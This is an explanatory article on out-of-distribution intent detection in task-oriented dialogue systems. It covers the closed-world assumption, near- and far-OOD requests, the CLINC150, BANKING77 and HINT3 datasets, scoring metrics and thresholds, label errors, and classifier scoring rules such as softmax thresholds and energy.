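# Out-of-distribution intent detection in task-oriented dialogue: why large language models struggle to flag unseen intents

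## What does it mean for a request to fall outside a dialogue system's intents?

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that helps people do a particular job by talking or typing, such as checking a bank balance, booking a flight or logging a blood pressure reading. Most such systems work from a fixed list of intents, which are the actions or answers a user may want, with one label for each. Intent detection maps a user's request to one of those labels, and out-of-distribution (OOD) intent detection recognizes when none of them fits. In 2019, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues pointed out in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* that the public datasets they compared offered no workable way to test this ability, because the labels were meant to cover every request.

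### From utterance to reply

In an example from *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026), a customer types "what's my balance?" to a bank's assistant. The intent detector labels this utterance "account balance". The label starts an action, here a lookup of the customer's account, and the system puts the figure into a reply. In the simplest designs, no later step goes back to the customer's words, so a wrong label leads to a wrong reply even if everything else works. Casanueva and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, call a wrong intent "the first point of failure of any conversational agent".

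Larson and colleagues illustrate the problem with three exchanges between a user and a personal-finance assistant. In the first, the user asks about a balance, and the system labels the request correctly. The second request matches none of the system's intents, but the system labels it anyway and gives an unrelated answer. The third also matches none, but the system flags it and gives a fallback response. A fallback is whatever a system does with a flagged request, such as saying that it cannot help or passing the user to a person.

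The label once selected a canned answer or a scripted flow. In many newer assistants, a language model writes the reply. Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024), in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, describe how the label selects the knowledge source, tool or programming interface that the model should use. If the label is wrong, the model may write a fluent reply based on the wrong documents.

A trained classifier or a large language model usually does the labelling. The classifier learns from example requests for each intent, then returns a probability for every label on its list. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of text to continue a passage, and it can take on a new task from written instructions, called a prompt. Zero-shot prompting gives the model only the names or descriptions of the intents, while few-shot prompting adds example requests for each. Sali and Toraman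 (2025), in *Navigating the Unknown*, tested both kinds of prompting with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They presented each intent as a "tool" the model could call, added a tool named "fallback" for everything else, and required the model to call a tool. In the few-shot runs, each intent came with up to 10 or up to 45 example requests.

### The closed-world assumption

Standard classifier training makes the closed-world assumption, which *DOC* (2017), a paper on text classification, defines as the assumption that any class in the test data must have appeared in training. For an assistant, that means every request fits some label. The usual classifier divides a total probability of 1 among its K labels, and the system picks the label with the largest share, so it has no way to indicate that none of them fits. If someone asks a banking assistant of this kind "how are my sports teams doing" (an entry in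 Larson and colleagues' collection), the system still picks a banking label.

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the open version of the task. Training examples carry labels from 1 to K. At test time the correct label y may be anything from 1 to K+1, where K+1 covers all new intents, and the goal is a function f for which f(x) ≠ y as rarely as possible over the test requests x. So the system has to sort the known requests correctly and also detect the new ones. Class K+1 can contain any number of different intents, which share nothing except their absence from the list. Designers rarely have examples of it, and any they do collect cover only a small part of what users might ask.

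Users break the closed-world assumption mainly because they have never seen the list of supported intents. Larson and colleagues call OOD requests inevitable for this reason. *Understanding Chatbot-mediated Task Management* (2018) supports this with a study of a task-management chatbot. The bot failed to understand about 10% of messages, often because people did not know its features and asked for something it could not do. One participant asked it to resend the study's consent form. Some of the failures were simple requests that the bot should have handled, so the 10% is an upper bound on the OOD share. Lang and colleagues add that the world keeps changing after training stops, which applies to large language models as well.

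An intent is known if it is on the system's list and unseen if it is not. An OOD request is one whose intent is unseen. These definitions depend only on the list, not on the wording of the request. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies decision models, which return a probability for each declared option without generating text. It gives the example of a customer who wants to change an address. The request goes to a dedicated address service if the system has one; otherwise, the same words should go to general support through the fallback option.

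The literature has no settled vocabulary. Larson and colleagues write "in-scope" and "out-of-scope", Lang and colleagues write "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution", and other papers use "out-of-domain", "unknown" or "open-world". The abbreviations are more confusing because "ID" has two meanings. In Lang and colleagues' survey it means in-distribution, so an ID request is one the system should handle. *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) uses "ID" for in-domain, and its "ID-OOS" requests are ones the system should flag.

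### A new intent or only a new wording

A request can look unlike the training examples because it asks for something outside the system's list of intents, or because it asks for something familiar in unfamiliar words. Researchers call the first case semantic shift. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) gives the example of a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers. The second case is covariate shift. In the notation of *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the rule from inputs to labels, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, "nuke all items on my todo list", a request in Larson and colleagues' data, is an unusual way to ask for an ordinary to-do list update.

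A dialogue system should flag a request with a new intent, but it should still classify a familiar intent expressed in unfamiliar language. Arora, Huang and He showed the difference in an experiment on film and business reviews instead of intents. They trained one model on film reviews to tell positive from negative, and another on the same reviews to estimate how probable a piece of text is. The probability estimate distinguished business reviews from film reviews almost perfectly, yet the first model classified the business reviews just as accurately as the film reviews (94.4% against 93.8%). Flagging reviews by their probability would therefore have flagged thousands that needed no flag. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes the same problem in image recognition, where detectors that rely on covariate shift misclassify familiar objects as new ones.

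Transcription errors in speech input are a particularly common form of covariate shift. Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, studied a smartwatch assistant that older and chronically ill people use in German-speaking countries. In one case the transcription software turned "Puls messen" (measure pulse) into the non-word "Pultmessen". The watch can measure a pulse, so the request was within its intents, but the transcribed text matched nothing the intent detector had learned.

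### Near-OOD and far-OOD

OOD requests also differ in how close they are to the known intents. Far-OOD requests belong to another domain. Near-OOD requests share the domain of the known intents but ask for something that the system does not offer. In Zhang and colleagues' banking example, a request for an online TV service is far-OOD, and a request for a banking service that the system does not support is near-OOD.

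Near-OOD requests are harder to detect than far-OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues tested both by removing five of 15 banking intents, choosing ones that closely resembled some of the remaining ten. For example, "when is my bill due" became unseen while "how much is my bill" stayed known. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained text model, on five examples of each remaining intent and flagged requests on which its confidence was low. This caught 97% of the far-OOD requests and 78% of the near-OOD ones.

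Shared words are a poor guide to how far a request falls from a system's intents. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical phone shop whose assistant's designer has listed "galaxy" as a synonym for "cell phone". A sentence about a galaxy of gas, dust and stars contains the listed word but is far-OOD, while a question about the latest Galaxy model is near-OOD if the assistant only takes orders.

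Near-OOD requests probably matter more in practice too, since people who open a banking app mostly want help with banking. Even people have trouble judging whether a request falls outside a system's intents. When Larson and colleagues asked crowd workers for requests outside the study's 150 intents, only about 69% of the requests they received actually were.

### What the two errors cost

A false acceptance assigns an OOD request to a known intent, and a false rejection flags a request as OOD when its intent is known. Larson and colleagues judge false acceptance to be worse because it gives the user a completely wrong response, while a false rejection only prompts the user to try again or tells them what the system covers. Schneider and colleagues, drawing on their experience running a real product, similarly class wrong actions and unwanted reactions as high risk, because users lose trust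 and leave, and unnecessary clarifying questions as low risk. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay when their chatbots fill gaps with invented answers that sound like policy.

The relative harm of the two errors determines how sure a system should be before it flags a request. Let p be the probability that the request is OOD, A the loss from a false acceptance and R the loss from a false rejection. Ignoring the chance of picking the wrong known intent, accepting the request has an expected loss of p × A, and flagging it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × R. The system should therefore flag the request when p is greater than R / (A + R). This threshold is 10% if a false acceptance is nine times as harmful as a false rejection, and 90% if the reverse is true.

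Wrongly rejecting a request is sometimes worse than wrongly accepting one. The smartwatch in Schneider and colleagues' study can place emergency calls, and rejecting such a request could do far more harm than giving an unwanted weather report. Schneider and colleagues describe missed emergencies as highly damaging, although their evaluation counts every error equally. In banking, the same problem can cause harm more slowly. Consumer Finance Monitor's *New CFPB report highlights concerns with growing use of chatbots* (2023) summarises a warning from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that chatbots may fail to recognise that a customer is disputing something. Compliance Week relays a complaint to the same regulator from a customer who had to pay late fees after a virtual assistant trapped them in an "endless loop with no way out". It is unclear from the complaint whether the customer's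 request was among the assistant's supported intents. The assumption that a fallback only makes the user repeat a question holds only if the second attempt works or a person is available to help.

False rejections are also common. About 6–7% of requests to the smartwatch assistant ended in a fallback, and Schneider and colleagues labelled 3,030 distinct utterances from these fallbacks. About 71% were accidental recordings of a television, a radio or a conversation with someone else. Another 24% were clear requests for something the watch could do, and only 3.4% were clear requests for something it could not. Excluding the accidental recordings, about four in five utterances were false rejections. The labels are based on transcripts, so they are partly guesses about what people meant, and the log contains no false acceptances, because those never triggered a fallback. Even so, a designer cannot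 treat the flagged requests as a list of missing features.

Companies have a reason to prefer a chatbot that wrongly answers a request over one that wrongly flags it as out of scope. Qian and colleagues report that businesses judge a chatbot by its containment rate, the share of conversations that do not go to a human agent. Every flag that leads to a handover lowers this rate, while a confident wrong answer does not unless the customer insists on a person.

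### What happens to a flagged request

The simplest fallback is a stock apology, such as the task-management bot's "Sorry, I could not understand. Could you rephrase?" This is little help to someone who wants a feature that does not exist. Schneider and colleagues argue that the response should depend on the cause. The watch should stay silent after an accidental recording, ask a clarifying question when the request is vague, explain its limits when the user wants something unsupported, and send the request to the right function when the system failed to find that function the first time.

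A clarifying question can also offer the user two or three likely intents to choose from. Qian and colleagues describe this as a way to keep conversations away from human agents, but if the request is OOD, every option is wrong. A system can instead pass the request to a larger and slower model, as in one of Xie and colleagues' examples, or to a person. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), California law will require businesses from 1 January to try to connect a customer who is stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or to call the customer back.

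Developers can also use flagged requests to expand the list of intents. In *Open-world Machine Learning*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe a cycle in which a system rejects unknown inputs, groups them into new classes and then learns those classes. To learn a new intent, a trained classifier needs new examples and another round of training, while a prompted model needs another line of text in its prompt. Rodrigues and Vas split Larson and colleagues' 150 intents into two imaginary apps with 75 each and trained a RoBERTa classifier on the first app only. It labelled 96.8% of the first app's requests correctly and none of the second's, since it had no output for any of the new labels. Claude Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, received only the relevant list of labels in its prompt and scored 94.3% on the first app and 93.9% on the second.

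## How is the ability to spot unseen intents tested and scored?

A test of OOD detection needs requests that fit none of the listed intents. Researchers either collect such requests or take a fully labeled dataset and remove some intents from the list, so that the requests with those labels become OOD. This choice affects how similar the OOD requests are to the known intents and what share of the test they make up, and both affect the scores.

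### Collecting OOD requests: CLINC150

Larson and colleagues collected a dataset, which later papers call CLINC150, of 22,500 requests for 150 known intents and 1,200 out-of-distribution requests. Crowd workers wrote the requests for 20 US cents per task. In the first round, workers wrote questions and commands on a given topic as they would put them to an assistant, and the researchers grouped the results into intents by hand. In further tasks, workers produced more examples by rewording requests or responding to a scenario. Each known intent has 100 requests for training, 20 for validation (choosing a system's settings) and 30 for testing.

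Some of the OOD requests are ones that workers wrote for one of the 150 intents but that matched none of them. The others came from prompts on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four requests from any one prompt. Typical results are "create a contact labeled mom" and "what's the extended zipcode for my address". The researchers set aside 100 OOD requests for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They also put all of a worker's known-intent requests into the same part of the dataset, so that a system could not do well by recognising one person's phrasing.

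Larson and colleagues see the variety of these requests as an advantage over hidden labels, which supply a few coherent groups of OOD requests. But few of these requests are close to any particular domain. When Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of them against two of CLINC150's ten domains, they found four related to banking and none to credit cards. For a banking assistant, CLINC150 is therefore almost entirely a far-OOD test, which is the easier kind.

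### Hiding intents: BANKING77

BANKING77 has no OOD requests of its own. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* introduced the dataset, which contains 13,083 customer-service queries to a bank, 10,003 for training and 3,080 for testing, covering 77 intents. Some intents are similar. For example, "Tell me why my topup wouldn't go through?" belongs to the failed top-up intent, while a query about a top-up that seemed to succeed before the money disappeared belongs to the reverted top-up intent.

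In *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020) turned BANKING77 into an OOD test using a procedure from earlier work on text classification. They kept 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known and removed all training requests for the others. The test set included requests with the hidden intents, all labeled "open". They averaged the results over ten runs because a score can depend on which intents are hidden. In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) used the same three proportions to test ChatGPT.

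Hiding some of a dataset's intents takes little work, and on a single-domain dataset every hidden intent is near-OOD. It also makes OOD requests very common. With 25% of BANKING77's intents known, the split is about 19 known to 58 hidden, so about 75% of the test requests are OOD. That share falls to about half when 50% of the intents are known and to about a quarter when 75% are known.

Papers also differ in whether a system's designer may see OOD examples before the test. *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) excludes hidden intents from both training and validation, so designers can't use them to set how readily the system flags a request. CLINC150 includes 100 OOD validation examples for that purpose. Scores from systems tuned on OOD examples are not directly comparable with scores from systems that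 had none.

### Requests from deployed assistants: HINT3

Test sets built from crowd-written requests or hidden labels only approximate what users ask. *HINT3* (Arora, Jain and colleagues, 2020) takes its test requests from the first messages that users sent to three live chatbots over 15 days. The bots served a mattress shop (SOFMattress), a fitness-supplement shop (Curekart) and an online gaming company (Powerplay11). Experts in each domain wrote the training requests after studying earlier user messages, but they wrote no OOD examples.

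| Dataset | Known intents | Training requests | Known test requests | OOD test requests | OOD share of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 150 | 15,000 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 18% |
| BANKING77, 25% known | about 19 | about 2,500 | about 760 | about 2,320 | about 75% |
| SOFMattress | 21 | 328 | 231 | 166 | 42% |
| Curekart | 28 | 600 | 452 | 539 | 54% |
| Powerplay11 | 59 | 471 | 275 | 708 | 72% |

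Many of HINT3's OOD requests are naturally near-OOD. One Curekart customer asked "Can diabetic patient have it", which is a reasonable question for a supplement shop, but the shop's bot had no intent for it. The messages also contain slang, spelling mistakes and missing words, which are rare in CLINC150's OOD requests.

HINT3's labels blur the difference between a new intent and a new wording, because annotators marked every message that mixed languages or used a non-Latin script as OOD. A system that correctly answered a question about mattress prices in Hindi script would lose marks, even though the bot supports that intent. The datasets also lack written definitions of the intents. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) therefore used GPT-3.5 to generate definitions from each intent's name and training requests. Its main test used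 6,492 real requests to an in-house deployed system, for which guidelines did exist, but outsiders cannot easily check such internal data.

### What each score measures

Suppose a test contains 1,000 requests, of which 800 have a known intent and 200 are OOD. The system does as follows:

| | Given the correct known intent | Given a wrong known intent | Flagged as OOD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
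| Known requests | 720 | 70 | 10 | 800 |
| OOD requests | not possible | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Let K be the number of known requests (800) and U the number of OOD requests (200). The system labels C of the known requests correctly (720) and flags F of them as OOD (10). It also flags D of the OOD requests (40). The usual scores are ratios of these counts. The last column gives their values if the system behaved the same way but only 2% of requests were OOD.

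| Score | Formula | 20% OOD | 2% OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-intent accuracy | C / K | 90% | 90% |
| False rejection rate | F / K | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| OOD recall | D / U | 20% | 20% |
| False acceptance rate | (U − D) / U | 80% | 80% |
| OOD precision | D / (D + F) | 80% | 24.6% |
| OOD F1 | 2D / (U + D + F) | 32% | 22.1% |
| Overall accuracy | (C + D) / (K + U) | 76% | 88.6% |

Zhang and colleagues specify that flagging a known request as unseen counts as an error in known-intent accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to the formula in the table. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so 80% precision and 20% recall give an F1 of 32%.

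The system accepts four out of five OOD requests in both columns, but its overall accuracy rises from 76% to 88.6% when OOD requests become rare. A system that never flagged anything might score even higher. With 2% OOD traffic, it would reach 89.4% if it correctly labeled the known requests that this system wrongly flags, even though its OOD recall would be zero.

### Macro-F1

Macro-F1 gives every class equal weight, however many requests it contains. For each class, precision is the share of requests given that label that really belong to it, and recall is the share of the class's requests that receive the label. Each class gets an F1 from these two numbers, and macro-F1 is their plain average:

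macro-F1 = (F1 of intent 1 + … + F1 of intent n + OOD F1) / (n + 1)

CLINC150 has 150 known intents, so the OOD class has a weight of 1/151, or about 0.7%, in macro-F1. If the system in the example raised its OOD F1 from 32% to 100% and the F1 of the known intents stayed the same, macro-F1 would rise by less than half a percentage point.

In practice the known intents' scores would change too, because each falsely accepted request lowers the precision of the intent it is assigned to. The example system assigns known intents to 950 requests, 160 of them OOD. Of the 950 labels, 720 are correct, so the pooled precision is 76%. Without the OOD requests it would be 91%. False acceptance therefore lowers macro-F1 indirectly, provided the test contains many OOD requests. The effect is larger when the errors are spread over many intents than when they are concentrated in a few, and it almost disappears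 when OOD requests are 2% of the total.

For this reason, most evaluations also report a separate score for the OOD class. Zhang, Xu and Lin report F1 separately for the open class and the known classes. Wang and colleagues use six scores: accuracy and macro-F1 for known intents, recall and F1 for OOD requests, and accuracy and macro-F1 overall.

### How the share of OOD requests changes the scores

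OOD F1 can be misleading when OOD requests are common. A system that flags every request as OOD has an OOD recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of OOD requests in the test. On BANKING77 with 25% of intents known, its OOD F1 would be about 86%, slightly above the 84.6% scored by the best method in Zhang, Xu and Lin's comparison. Its macro-F1, however, would be about 4%, compared with 71.6% for the best method.

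The score for flagging every request as OOD falls to about 67% when half of the intents are known and to about 40% when three quarters are. The best method's OOD F1 also fell, to 78.4% and then 66.5%, but its lead over flagging everything grew. A drop in OOD F1 as more intents are known can therefore come partly from the smaller share of OOD requests, and does not by itself mean that the system is worse at spotting them.

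Recall and the false rejection rate do not depend on the mix of requests. Precision does, and anyone who knows the two rates can calculate it for their own traffic. If π is the share of requests that are OOD, r the OOD recall and f the false rejection rate, then

OOD precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If 2% of traffic is OOD, about three out of four flags are false alarms at the example system's rates. This assumes that OOD requests in deployment are as difficult as those in the test, which may be wrong if a larger share of them are near-OOD.

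The share of OOD requests varies in real traffic, so there is no standard figure for a test to copy. In HINT3's samples of live traffic, between 42% and 72% of requests are OOD, although the rule about mixed languages raises these figures. In the three datasets of real shopping queries that Arora, Jain and Merugu used, the share ranges from 10% to 27%. It depends on what the assistant covers and what users expect of it.

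### Thresholds and AUROC

Many systems score how unusual each request looks and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false rejections and increases false acceptances, so a recall figure means little without the false rejection rate at the same threshold. Researchers often fix one error rate and report the other. For example, they may set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of known requests, then report the false acceptance rate, often called FPR95.

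AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds at once. The curve plots OOD recall against the false rejection rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen known request, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(score of OOD > score of known) + ½ P(scores equal)

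Suppose three known requests score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD requests score 0.5 and 0.9. The OOD request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one known and one OOD request, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The share of OOD requests does not affect AUROC. However, the system has to run at one threshold, and a high AUROC does not guarantee good results at that threshold.

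A language model that returns only a label provides no score to threshold, so it has one recall (r) and one false rejection rate (f). If flagged requests count as 1 and accepted ones as 0, AUROC reduces to (1 + r − f) / 2. The example system would get 0.59.

How researchers choose the threshold also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues choose the value that maximises known-intent accuracy plus OOD recall on validation data. This weights a percentage point of each equally, whatever the share of OOD requests (π). For a real system, that is right only if a false acceptance does about (1 − π)/π times as much harm as a false rejection, which is four times when 20% of requests are OOD and 49 times when 2% are.

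Larson and colleagues picked the threshold with the best validation score across all intents, counting OOD as an intent. Only 3% of validation requests were OOD, compared with 18% of test requests. If the validation score weighted every request equally, it would have favoured thresholds that flag too few test requests.

The HINT3 paper reports results at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 to show the best that a system could achieve. This is fair for comparing systems under ideal tuning, but a designer without labelled out-of-distribution requests cannot know which threshold is best.

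### Answers that fit no category

The formulas cover only two kinds of answer, a listed intent or a flag, but a language model can write anything. When Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT all 150 CLINC150 intents, about 8.5% of its answers were neither a listed intent nor "unknown", and the researchers counted these as task failures. Counting an invented label as a flag would give a higher OOD recall than counting it as an error. If the software sent invented labels and flags to the same fallback, a user would see no difference.

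Limits on answer length can also distort scores. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, allowed each model 20 tokens, or about 15 words. One small reasoning model scored zero on a voice-assistant dataset because it used all its tokens on reasoning before giving an answer.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, found signs that many of the dataset's labels are wrong. They first trained a classifier on part of the training data and had it predict the labels of the rest, repeating this until every request had a prediction. They flagged 965 requests as possible errors by comparing these predictions with the given labels. They then looked for pairs of requests with very similar meanings but different labels, which gave 590 requests. The two lists shared 127 requests, so together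 they contained 1,428, or 14% of the 10,003 training requests.

Some of these are clearly errors. For example, "how many days processing new card?" is labeled as a contactless payment that does not work. Others show that some intents overlap. "How long will it take for me to get my card?" is labeled "card arrival", while "Can you tell me how long it takes for a new card to come?" is labeled "card delivery estimate".

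The true error rate is probably lower than the 14%. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, asked crowd workers to check labels that the first of these methods had flagged in ten popular datasets, and only 51% were wrong. At that rate, about 7% of BANKING77's training labels would be errors. Ying and Thomas also report that removing the flagged requests raised a classifier's F1 from 0.878 to 0.920. This is weak evidence of bad labels, because a similar classifier had already got most of the flagged requests wrong, so removing them would raise the score even if every label were correct.

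Overlapping intents cause more trouble in OOD tests than in ordinary classification. Zhang and colleagues made a version of BANKING77 that hides 27 intents, including "card delivery estimate", but keeps "card arrival". If a customer asks how long a new card takes to come, "card arrival" is a sensible answer, but the test may count it as a false acceptance.

Some of CLINC150's labels are wrong. In *Agentic Clustering*, their paper on grouping texts with language models, Löwe and Silcock (2026) examined cases where their method disagreed with the dataset's labels. The request "give me the weather forecast for today" is labeled OOD even though weather is one of the 150 intents. In the other direction, five requests to change the name on a credit card account are labeled as requests to change a PIN, and three about a lost school report card are labeled as reports of a lost bank card. Löwe and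 Silcock do not estimate how common such errors are, but a few dozen among the 1,000 OOD test requests would be enough to obscure the difference between two systems with recalls of 95% and 97%.

HINT3's annotators agreed on 75.8% of SOFMattress requests, 80.0% of Curekart requests and 73.4% of Powerplay11 requests, and domain experts settled the rest. The HINT3 paper attributes the disagreement to unclear criteria for what counts as an intent. The SOFMattress message "Covid19 how can you deliver" is labeled OOD, but all four commercial and open-source platforms in the study assigned it to the intent for checking whether the shop delivers to a postcode, a mistake a person might make too.

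### Test data in a model's training text

The web text that language models learn from may include the test itself. Researchers call this data contamination, although *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no agreed definition of it. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool for finding exact passages in web-scale text and identifies several ways test questions end up in such text. Some tests use material already on the web, other tests and quizzes copy from existing tests, and blogs and papers quote test items as examples. In most contaminated cases, the answer appeared with the question.

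Neither work measured contamination of intent datasets. Contamination is still a risk, because CLINC150, BANKING77 and HINT3 have been on public websites since 2019 or 2020, and research papers quote many of their requests along with the labels. A model trained on these pairs could reproduce a memorized label instead of inferring it from the request. The effect on hidden intents is harder to predict. A model may have memorized that a request belongs to "card delivery estimate" and flag it because that label is missing from the list, without comparing the request to the listed intents.

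Arora, Jain and Merugu tried to limit this problem by replacing each intent's name with a random code, such as "Label-" and a number, and giving the model a written description of each intent. This prevents the model from simply repeating a memorised label. It also removes the clues in descriptive names, so the scores may be lower than those of a deployed system that uses such names.

### Datasets that have become too easy

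A test on which almost every system does well cannot show which one is better. Ganesh and colleagues call a dataset saturated when more than half of the models they test exceed 80% accuracy. They tested 41 publicly downloadable language models with up to 9 billion parameters on eight intent datasets, using zero-shot prompts. SNIPS, a dataset of voice assistant requests with only seven intents, was saturated, with 32 of the 41 models above 80%. BLOOM-7B scored 91.4% on SNIPS but averaged only 20.8% across the study's dataset groups.

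No model exceeded 80% on BANKING77 or on any of the three HINT3 sets. The models were fairly small and were choosing between known intents, so these results do not show how the largest current models would do or how hard it is to spot OOD requests in the same data. Ganesh and colleagues also used only the first 500 test requests from each of the larger datasets. They checked whether these were representative for only one, a travel dataset, where the most common intent made up 74.6% of the first 500 requests and 70.8% of the full test set.

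The best model reached only 53.7% on Powerplay11, but HINT3's annotators also agreed least often on that dataset. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from disputed labels, so low scores alone don't make a dataset a good test.

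## How do trained classifiers decide that a request is new?

A trained intent classifier has an encoder, which turns the request into a vector of several hundred numbers, and a head, which uses that vector to score each known intent. To detect OOD requests, designers add a rule that either accepts the highest-scoring intent or flags the request as OOD. Some rules use the head's scores, and others use the vector's position relative to the training examples' vectors.

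### The encoder and the head

The encoder is usually a model such as BERT, which learns from large amounts of text by predicting missing words. Designers then fine-tune it, which means that they continue its training on labelled requests. In the classifiers that Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues tested, the encoder produces a vector h of 768 numbers, and the head computes

f = Wh + b

where W and b are learned weights. The result has one number for each known intent, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

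p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K))

Fine-tuning raises the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct intent for each training request. None of these requests has an unseen intent, so fine-tuning does not directly control how the classifier responds to requests that do.

The head divides the space of possible vectors into one region per intent, and many of these regions extend without limit. Suppose b is zero and a request has the logits 4, 1 and 0 and a top probability of 0.936. A vector twice as long in the same direction has the logits 8, 2 and 0 and a top probability of 0.997. The classifier can therefore become more confident as a vector moves further from anything in its training data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues call this danger open space risk.

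### An extra "none" class

One remedy is to collect OOD requests and train the head on K + 1 classes, the K known intents plus "none of these". The system flags a request when "none of these" has the highest probability. This needs no threshold, but the classifier learns about OOD requests only from the examples the designer thought to collect.

Designers can also make artificial OOD examples. *DROID* (2025), by Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, describes a method that takes the vectors of two requests with different known intents and mixes them:

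h_OOD = θ × h_1 + (1 − θ) × h_2, with θ drawn at random between 0 and 1

*Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (2021) trains a (K + 1)-class head using two kinds of substitute OOD examples. Mixtures of two known intents serve as difficult examples because they lie between those intents, and unrelated sentences from general text serve as easy ones. The trained head needs no threshold, but real OOD requests may lie elsewhere than the mixtures.

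### A threshold on the top probability

A second rule needs no OOD training examples. The system flags a request if

max p_k ≤ δ

where δ is a threshold between 0 and 1. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed this as a simple standard for other methods to beat. The rule works with any model that returns probabilities, and *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) applies it to language models too. The 2016 paper also warned that the top probability is misleading as a measure of confidence on its own, since classifiers often give high probabilities to inputs that they get wrong.

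Larson and colleagues compared both approaches on CLINC150 in 2019. They also tried a two-stage design, in which one classifier decides whether a request is OOD and another labels the accepted requests. Their results for BERT were:

| Scheme | OOD training examples | Known-intent accuracy | OOD recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Threshold | none | 96.2% | 52.3% |
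| Two stages, with known requests cut to 1,000 | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Two stages, with Wikipedia sentences as further OOD examples | 250 + 14,750 | 96.0% | 40.4% |

The chatbot platform Rasa, trained with an extra class and 250 OOD examples, had the best OOD recall in the study at 66.0%, but its known-intent accuracy was only 90.9%. Adding 150 real OOD requests helped BERT with an extra class far more than thousands of Wikipedia sentences helped the two-stage design. Wikipedia sentences don't look much like requests to an assistant, so a classifier can learn to separate them without learning much about unseen intents.

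These recall figures are out of date, and they partly reflect where Larson and colleagues set the threshold. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) tested the top-probability rule on the same dataset in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*. With RoBERTa as the encoder, a threshold that caught 95% of OOD requests wrongly flagged 11.6% of known ones. A classifier that only counted words could also catch 95%, but it wrongly flagged 31.7% of known requests. In the 2019 study, a word-counting classifier with a threshold caught 18%.

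A tuned threshold may still detect OOD requests better than an extra class. *AutoIntent* (2025), which describes a tool for building text classifiers automatically, reports better OOD detection on CLINC150 with tuned thresholds than rival tools achieved with an extra class. The tools also differed in other ways, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

### Energy

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If every logit rises by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same, so the overall level of the logits has no effect on a probability threshold. Two requests can therefore look identical to that rule even if one matches its best intent much more strongly:

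| | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4, 1, 0 | 2, −1, −2 |
| Sum of their exponentials | 58.3 | 7.9 |
| Top probability | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Logarithm of the sum | 4.07 | 2.07 |

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the level, called the energy:

E = −T × log(exp(f_1/T) + … + exp(f_K/T))

T is a constant called the temperature, usually 1. The system flags a request if its energy is above a threshold. Request A has an energy of −4.07 and request B has an energy of −2.07, so with a threshold of −3 the system accepts A and flags B.

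Liu and colleagues show that, at a temperature of 1, the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the highest logit. Known inputs tend to have a higher top logit and a lower energy, so the two differences partly cancel in the sum. They cancel completely for A and B, where −4.07 + 4 and −2.07 + 2 both equal −0.07.

In their experiments on images, a classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave a top probability of 1.0 to a photograph of that kind and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, but the energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. When the classifier accepted 95% of known images, energy reduced the average false acceptance rate over six sets of OOD images from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six sets.

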